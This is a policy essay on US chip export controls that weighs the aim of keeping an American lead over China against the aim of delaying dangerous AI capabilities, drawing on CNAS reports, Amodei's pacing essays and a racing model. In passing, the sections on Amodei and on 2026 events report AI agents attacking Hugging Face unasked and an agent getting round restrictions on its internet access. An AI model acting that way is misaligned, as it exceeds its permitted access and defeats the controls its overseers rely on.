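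If the aim is to stay ahead of China, selling American chips to other countries makes sense. Replacing a data centre is expensive, so a country that builds with American chips will probably keep using them. American companies can then set the terms of use, and Huawei loses a customer.

The effect on safety is mixed. If a country is going to build data centres anyway, it is safer if the operator has to check customers and protect the models stored there. But new data centres also create more places where developers could train a dangerous model or thieves could steal one.

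Egan cites warnings about autonomous cyberattacks and biological weapons, and she compares unsafe AI development abroad to a foreign laboratory whose poor safety causes a pandemic. She thinks global standards should eventually include China. The pandemic comparison is a safety argument, because an accident in a friendly country could be as deadly as one in a hostile country. But it supports stricter conditions than she proposes for the Gulf states. She wants their data centres to protect models from theft, check who uses the chips and prevent diversion to China. These measures would not show whether a Gulf developer's own model was dangerous.

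The deals announced in May 2025 also show how unclear the term "subfrontier" is. Of the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the Emirati deal, a fifth, or 100,000, were reportedly to go to G42, the country's leading AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. Even if G42's chips were only as fast as H100s, in 74 days one year's allotment could do 6.4 × 10^26 calculations, Epoch AI's estimate of the number used to train xAI's Grok 4, the most compute-intensive model when Egan wrote.

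The Emirates would have had far less compute than the United States, but G42 alone would have had enough for a frontier training run. This arrangement could easily meet Egan's test that the Gulf states not overtake America. A safety-based limit would have to address what G42 could train.

Both aims also suffer if Gulf partners share technology with China. G42 agreed to divest its Chinese holdings as part of a deal with Microsoft, but they reportedly went to another fund controlled by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Saudi Arabia has made no such promise, and its main supplier of 5G equipment is Huawei.

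Egan rejects some critics' argument that strict conditions would push the Gulf states towards Chinese chips, because China can't yet meet its own demand, let alone theirs. Her reasoning is convincing for now, and it applies equally to safety conditions. If the Emirates have no other source of chips, Washington could ask G42 to keep Chinese users out and also let outsiders test its most advanced models. Washington's bargaining power will shrink as Huawei makes more chips.

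### American developers

Export controls do not limit what American developers can train at home. Even the diffusion rule's control on model parameters, which BIS removed in November 2026, applied only to exports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

To preserve the American lead, the government would mostly try to get these companies more chips and electricity. Egan describes waits of four to seven years to connect a data centre to the grid in Virginia, and she thinks recent orders to speed up approvals won't be enough. If shortages persist, she suggests building frontier clusters with Australia and the United Kingdom, which already share military technology with the United States under the AUKUS agreement. One model is Pine Gap, a secret base in the Australian desert run jointly by the United States and Australia.

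Egan would trust only these two allies with the most advanced training runs, because the runs might produce unexpected and dangerous capabilities. A training run in Texas might produce them too. Yet under her proposals, a cluster in the Australian outback would follow American security standards at a remote, guarded site, while the Texas run would face no new conditions. Her report is about compute abroad, so the omission isn't surprising, and a company in Texas is already subject to American law. But to prevent dangerous capabilities, the government would have to regulate training runs wherever they took place.

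A safety rule would also have to cover security inside the laboratory and tests during development, because testing models just before release would not be enough. Egan points out that laboratories use their new models internally first, including to develop the next generation. This helps American companies pull ahead, but it also means that a model could cause harm months before the public knows it exists.

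Scharre's suggestion of a lower reporting threshold for training runs comes closer to this than anything in Egan's report. Reporting alone wouldn't stop a company from building such a model, but it would warn officials in advance.

Stronger rules could shorten the United States' lead. If every new American model had to wait three months for testing while Chinese developers carried on as before, the average Chinese lag, which Epoch AI measured at seven months, would fall to four. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have to wait longer for access to them, and because American companies could keep working on their next models during the tests. Someone who cares only about the lead would still be reluctant to accept the delay. The safety rationale would justify it if the tests found dangers that the company could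 fix.

### Total compute or one adequate cluster

The American lead depends mostly on total compute, while a dangerous training run depends on how much compute one developer can use at once. Suppose a country has 12,000 H100s. They could do 10^26 calculations in about 96 days in a single cluster running at full speed. If they were spread evenly across 20 unconnected data centres, the country would have the same total compute, but the chips would be much less useful for frontier training because each group of 600 would need more than five years to do the same number of calculations.

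The November 2026 rule's threshold of about 760 H200s applies to a single data centre, or to several that work together as one system. Unlinked data centres are counted separately, so Chinese companies could rent 700 H200s in each of 20 places without triggering the requirement. Those 14,000 chips would add only 0.7 per cent to a national stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, which would hardly affect the American lead.

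Even one of those rentals could matter for safety, since it would be enough to train another Kimi K2.5 within months or to adapt an existing model much sooner. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. He judges that this was enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adapt it with further training) but far too few to train a new one. The rental is therefore a small threat to the American lead, but someone adapting a model to help with cyberattacks would not need to train a new one.

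The two aims would also move the threshold in opposite directions over time. If efficiency keeps improving at the eight-month rate, BIS would have to lower the threshold from 12 million TPP to 1.5 million, or about 95 H200s, by November 2028 to keep blocking the same capability. But Egan reports that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months, so BIS could raise the threshold about 20-fold, to roughly 15,600 H200s, and still keep Chinese tenants the same distance behind the frontier.

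Lowering the threshold forever would not be practical. If it were halved every eight months, it would reach a single eight-chip server in the spring of 2031, and BIS would be trying to regulate ordinary small businesses. Before then, the government would need to rely more on controlling dangerous models themselves. The diffusion rule's control on model parameters was one way to do that, though it exempted published models.

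Nvidia has adopted a rule that serves neither safety nor competition well. It told customers that it would not sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Under that test alone, a provider with 40,000 GPUs could rent 20,000 to Chinese companies and still buy from Nvidia, while a provider with 100 GPUs could not if it rented them 51.

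CNAS authors have considered both total compute and the size of individual clusters. Egan and Sanders objected to the H200 sales mainly because of how much they would add to China's total compute. Egan's plan for other countries also limits individual clusters, but it sets those limits relative to the American frontier, so they would rise as the frontier advanced. Scharre's suggestion for domestic reporting points the other way. Fist and Grunewald's 2023 ceiling on smuggled chips would also have kept individual clusters small for some time.

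### The four choices side by side

| Choice | What would best protect the lead | What would best delay dangerous capabilities | What CNAS authors proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or renting chips | Rent limited amounts, check whether tenants are Chinese and keep the power to cut them off | Check every large tenant and test what it trains | Egan and Heim: rent to China instead of selling, with customer checks and a shut-off |
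| Other countries | Sell widely to friends, but keep the largest clusters at home and chips out of China | Limit the number of places that can train dangerous models, and test the models trained there | Egan: keep the frontier with the closest allies and supply others with less compute, under security conditions |
| American developers | Provide more chips and electricity | Apply the same tests and security rules as abroad | Egan: build with Australia and the UK if power runs short. Scharre: consider lowering the reporting threshold |
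| Total compute or one cluster | Limit China's total, and let the cluster threshold rise with the frontier | Limit individual clusters, and lower the threshold as methods improve | Egan and Sanders: hold down China's total. Fist and Grunewald: allow only tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year |

Location verification, a larger enforcement budget and rewards for informants serve both aims because they make smuggling harder whichever banned country the chips are going to. Checks on large cloud customers would also serve both if they covered every nationality and providers shared enough information to spot a job split among several of them. Tan suggests auditing customers once they rent more than a certain amount of compute, which is a workable place to start.

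Security standards for data centres and laboratories may be the most useful rules. When someone steals a model, the United States loses some of its lead, and the thief gains a dangerous capability without paying to train the model. Egan recommends strong protection against theft in the Gulf and wants international standards for data centre security. Applying the same standards to American laboratories would protect the models most worth stealing, and would reduce the lead much less than a limit on training would.

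## Does a longer American lead make AI development safer?

One argument would reconcile safety with competition. A country far ahead of its rivals can slow down to test its systems without losing its lead, so anything that lengthens the lead, including chip controls, also makes careful development possible. The argument holds only if the lead is longer than the delay, the leader knows roughly how long the lead is, and the leader uses it for safety instead of pulling further ahead.

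### Amodei's version

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years. Semafor summarised his advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thinks may be possible if Washington acts against chip smuggling and the copying of American models. It thinks such a lead would also help in talks with Chinese experts on safety.

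By September, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. His reasons, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because researchers could learn little about the risks of later models from the weak ones they had.

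He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Chip controls would help make the slowdown possible. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the essay also urges policymakers not to sell China advanced chips and to crack down on smuggling, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he acknowledges that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

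Anthropic would gain commercially from measures that hold back cheaper Chinese rivals. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### A model of racing and safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

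Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will therefore cut corners if:

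s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can't raise its safety above Δ/e, the gap between the teams divided by the hostility between them, without tempting the second team to overtake it. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e, and it falls to zero once the gap is at least as large as the hostility.

With a gap of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If chip controls doubled the gap to 0.4, the chance would fall to 20 per cent, which would support Amodei's argument. But if the controls also doubled hostility to 1, the chance would return to 60 per cent. The relevant hostility is the second team's, because that team decides whether to cut corners. When the model is applied to chip controls, Beijing's attitude to an American victory matters as much as the size of the American lead.

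Knowledge of rivals' positions can also make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with hostility of 1, whose capabilities might be anywhere from 0 to 2:

- If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because cutting corners costs more than the better chance of winning is worth.
- If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number, and the average chance of disaster is 33 per cent.
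- If each knows both capabilities, the average is 42 per cent. In a quarter of races the gap is above 1 and the leader is completely safe, but close races become reckless enough to outweigh this.

With two teams, the race is safest on average when neither team knows its own position or its rival's. When hostility is low and the teams are close, knowing only one's own position can be worse than knowing both. A large lead is reassuring when the runner-up can see it, but a small lead is more dangerous when both teams know how small it is. Extra teams add to the danger, partly because they tend to narrow the gap between first and second.

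### The nearest rival may be American

American AI companies compete with each other, but people who argue for a longer lead treat the United States as one team. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes a frontier dominated by two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

In the model, the leader's safety level depends on its gap over the nearest rival, whether that rival is American or Chinese. Suppose the leading American company has a capability of 1, its American rival 0.95 and the best Chinese company 0.6, with hostility of 0.5 among all three. The leader is only 0.05 ahead of its American rival, so its safety level is just 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. Without the American rival, the chance would be 20 per cent. With that rival still in the race, chip controls that cut the Chinese company's capability to 0.3 would leave the chance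 of disaster at 90 per cent.

American companies may mind losing to each other much less than losing to China. If hostility between the two American companies were only 0.1, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5. Its American rival would still set that limit, because the leader could choose 0.8 if it faced only the Chinese company.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the race among American companies for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that a company in front speeds up the whole field, but he thinks a careful leader can also pull its rivals towards better practices, for example when recruits tell other companies that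 they chose Anthropic for its safety work. Armstrong and his colleagues leave this kind of influence out of their model.

If American companies agreed on common limits, their lead over China would matter more than their leads over each other, and lengthening it could make them more careful. That agreement is Amodei's second step, and he says parts of it are legally difficult and need government support. Without it, chip controls slow Chinese developers, who may not be the competitors causing American companies to rush.

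The model also ends when the first team wins, but a Chinese developer would probably reach the same capability some months after an American one, and the American company's care would not make the Chinese model safe. A longer lead helps if defenders use the time to prepare, or if the leader develops safety methods that followers adopt. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to have a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Someone who cared only about the lead would object to sharing it because of the capability gain.

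### Is the lead long enough to spend?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure of six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power.

If American developers slow down while Chinese developers continue at the same speed, the extra time the Americans gain before China catches up equals their lead, however much they slow down. At half speed, for example, a lead of six and a half months would last 13 months, in which the Americans would make the progress that normally takes them six and a half. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, about two to four times the lead. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be enough, but tighter chip controls alone would probably add only weeks or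 a few months.

However, Chinese developers would probably slow down. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding close behind another to save energy, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models and methods to copy. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would be learning from work that was six months older, and the gap might stay the same or widen.

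ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China, and it describes two ways to slow them down. Delaying releases would allow time to test models before the public gets them, but companies would keep building stronger ones internally. Limiting the compute or automated research that companies use would slow the growth of capabilities, as Amodei wants, but the United States would lose a good part of its lead. ChinaTalk expects some of the lead to survive, because even a large cut in compute causes only a moderate delay and because China is short of chips. On this view, chip controls contribute to safety by letting the United States slow down while losing less of its lead.

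The leader may not know how far ahead it is. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher and writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it lasts, and why it should matter more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. China may be pursuing a different lead from the one Americans measure. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, it plans to accept weaker models for about ten years while it catches up in chipmaking, and to get ahead in applying AI.

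Even people with similar estimates of the American lead draw opposite conclusions from it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours sees a similar gap as no reason to rule out slowing down, because Chinese companies could not keep up without American help.

The disagreement is partly about how long the leader's advantage would last. If the first country to build some decisive system gains lasting power over the others, giving up any of the lead to make development safer is risky, but if the advantage is temporary, it is reasonable to give up a few months to avoid an accident. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible and also wants to use some of it to slow down, which leaves open how large it must be before slowing down begins.

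### What companies and Washington did in 2026

Companies slowed down in 2026, though mainly after accidents. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some training of its latest models after the Hugging Face attack. It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

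The pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the model, since two close American rivals each slowed down somewhat. They are weaker evidence that a lead over China makes companies careful. Two weeks is less than a tenth of a six-and-a-half-month lead, and the companies said they paused because of failures in their own systems, which would have been alarming regardless of what China was doing.

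Anthropic's policy fits the argument better. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A longer lead would therefore make Anthropic more likely to pause, but the competitor could just as easily be another American company, such as OpenAI, as a Chinese one, such as DeepSeek.

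The federal government has been less willing to use the lead to slow down. Kumari reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Amodei welcomed it as advocating steps similar to his own, but it is voluntary. Chatham House describes the purpose of the chip controls as slowing Chinese AI so that the United States has more time to advance its own capabilities. A government with that aim would use the extra time to speed up AI development.

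In his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation to fill the gap by requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and by setting speed limits on AI that improves itself. He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this sort of optimism instead of arguing for it. This matters because extra time is only valuable if researchers can use it to make AI safer. Amodei partly answers the complaint in his September essay, where he describes current models as a rich source of evidence about how AI goes wrong, but nobody has shown how much a year of such research would reduce the risk.

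### Do chip controls make agreement harder?

Some Chinese and Western authors think the controls make AI more dangerous by feeding mistrust and delaying an agreement. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the added mistrust would appear as a rise in e, the enmity between teams. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports her view and her warning that China would not accept risk rules written by Washington alone.

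In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing observes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks with China while expanding sanctions and export controls against it. She criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, and makes the modest request that neither government impose new restrictions just before a meeting. She also worries that distrust could lead a country to mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

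Chinese state media treat even Amodei's proposal to slow down as part of the contest. According to Alberto, the Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That reaction is understandable, because his plan combines restraint at home with measures to keep China as far behind as possible. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aim of American policy changed from preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general to slowing down China.

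Some Western authors worry about escalation. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) accept that both countries have logical reasons to compete, but argue that unchecked escalation by either could endanger everyone, and urge Trump to seek an AI deal. MacCarthy (2026) sees official talks as an "off-ramp" from a conflict in which each side seeks an advantage over the other.

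It is hard to know how much difference the controls make. The best evidence that they matter is the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. The two governments didn't hold another official dialogue on AI for more than two years, and AI models improved enormously in that time.

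But relations between the two countries break down for many reasons, including some that have little to do with chips. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call on an emergency line.

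Others think pressure makes agreement more likely. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes its American author's meetings in Beijing with Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories. Every one of them brought up Washington's AI policies, which the article takes as a sign that the policies are working. But when the author mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had eventually coordinated on nuclear weapons, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Officials who think that way may see an agreement as a trap, and more pressure could confirm their suspicion.

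### The dialogue agreed in May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit on 13 to 15 May to restart official talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks and said they were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". This aim is closer to the safety rationale than almost anything Washington has said about chips, because it concerns terrorists and criminals whom both governments fear.

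The talks took longer to arrange. CNA's *US-China AI race* reports that American and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September, where Washington proposed that each side notify the other of serious AI incidents. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the United States announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios (September 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". BIS's rule on rented chips followed in November, and the agreement on the three chip bills followed in December. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid this kind of timing.

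Kimmel asked 13 people with experience of such talks to rate 12 possible topics. The seven former US officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk, and using new models to find flaws in open-source software. The six participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic, but the two groups agreed that the topics were valuable. The most promising topics for feasibility and value combined included chemical, biological and nuclear threats and the dangers from non-state groups. The sample is tiny and comes mostly from Kimmel's own contacts.

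Some also want the talks to cover the speed of development. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss it in September. The obstacle is checking that the other side has slowed down. China's latest safety framework lists several of the risks that worry Amodei, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. But as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the framework is only guidance and gives independent evaluators no right to continuing access inside a laboratory. American law doesn't give them that right either.

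### Trading chips for safety

The United States could make a "chips for safety" deal with China, easing export controls in return for commitments on AI safety. Singer, who works on China at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a broad truce in the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

His commentary doesn't give detailed reasons, but there are good ones. A government can quietly abandon a promise about testing while the chips it received keep working for years. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, and Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable. Safety promises would have the same problem unless inspectors could enter Chinese laboratories. It would be better to trade access to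 rented chips, which the provider could cut off if China broke its word.

The safety and competition rationales lead to different answers if verification becomes possible. Suppose China offered to test every frontier model for biological and hacking risks before publishing its weights, and let outsiders confirm the results. Somebody worried about dangerous capabilities might well accept selling China some H200s in return, because anyone can download those models. Somebody who wanted the longest possible lead would still see the extra chips as a loss.

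Singer instead proposes a narrow discussion of how to test models for extreme risks, such as how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. Neither side would reveal its methods for extracting sensitive data from models or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. He thinks this has become possible because China has invested more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has run its own evaluations of extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his company's.

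CNAS's earlier commentary *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) took much the same view. It expected China to complain about export controls and the United States to raise human rights abuses, and it advised both sides to move quickly to subjects where their interests coincide, such as testing standards and human control of nuclear weapons. Kimmel likewise thinks export controls belong in the existing economic talks. Keeping them out of the AI dialogue avoids an argument that the dialogue can't settle, but it also prevents either side from offering chips as an incentive.

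Daniel Remler of CNAS, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the 2024 dialogue, gives competition a larger role in his commentary *China's AI Diplomacy Is Working*. According to CNAS's summary, the United States must treat the dialogue as part of the competition with China if it wants to keep its lead and make "meaningful progress on safety". This links safety and competition more directly than the smuggling papers do.

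Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing gains influence in developing countries by presenting itself as a leader in AI governance, even when its contributions are mostly for show. They want the United States to help write international rules so that the rules don't favour Chinese companies. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials value AI talks with China for what they would reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

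A competitor can therefore have good reasons to talk, and can share testing methods without giving much away. But *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that using the talks mainly to gather intelligence is risky, because two rivals who learn that they are close may each take fewer precautions. A mutual slowdown that inspectors could verify would be a harder case for Remler's approach, because it might reduce the American lead while making both countries safer, and CNAS's summary names both the lead and safety as goals without ranking them.
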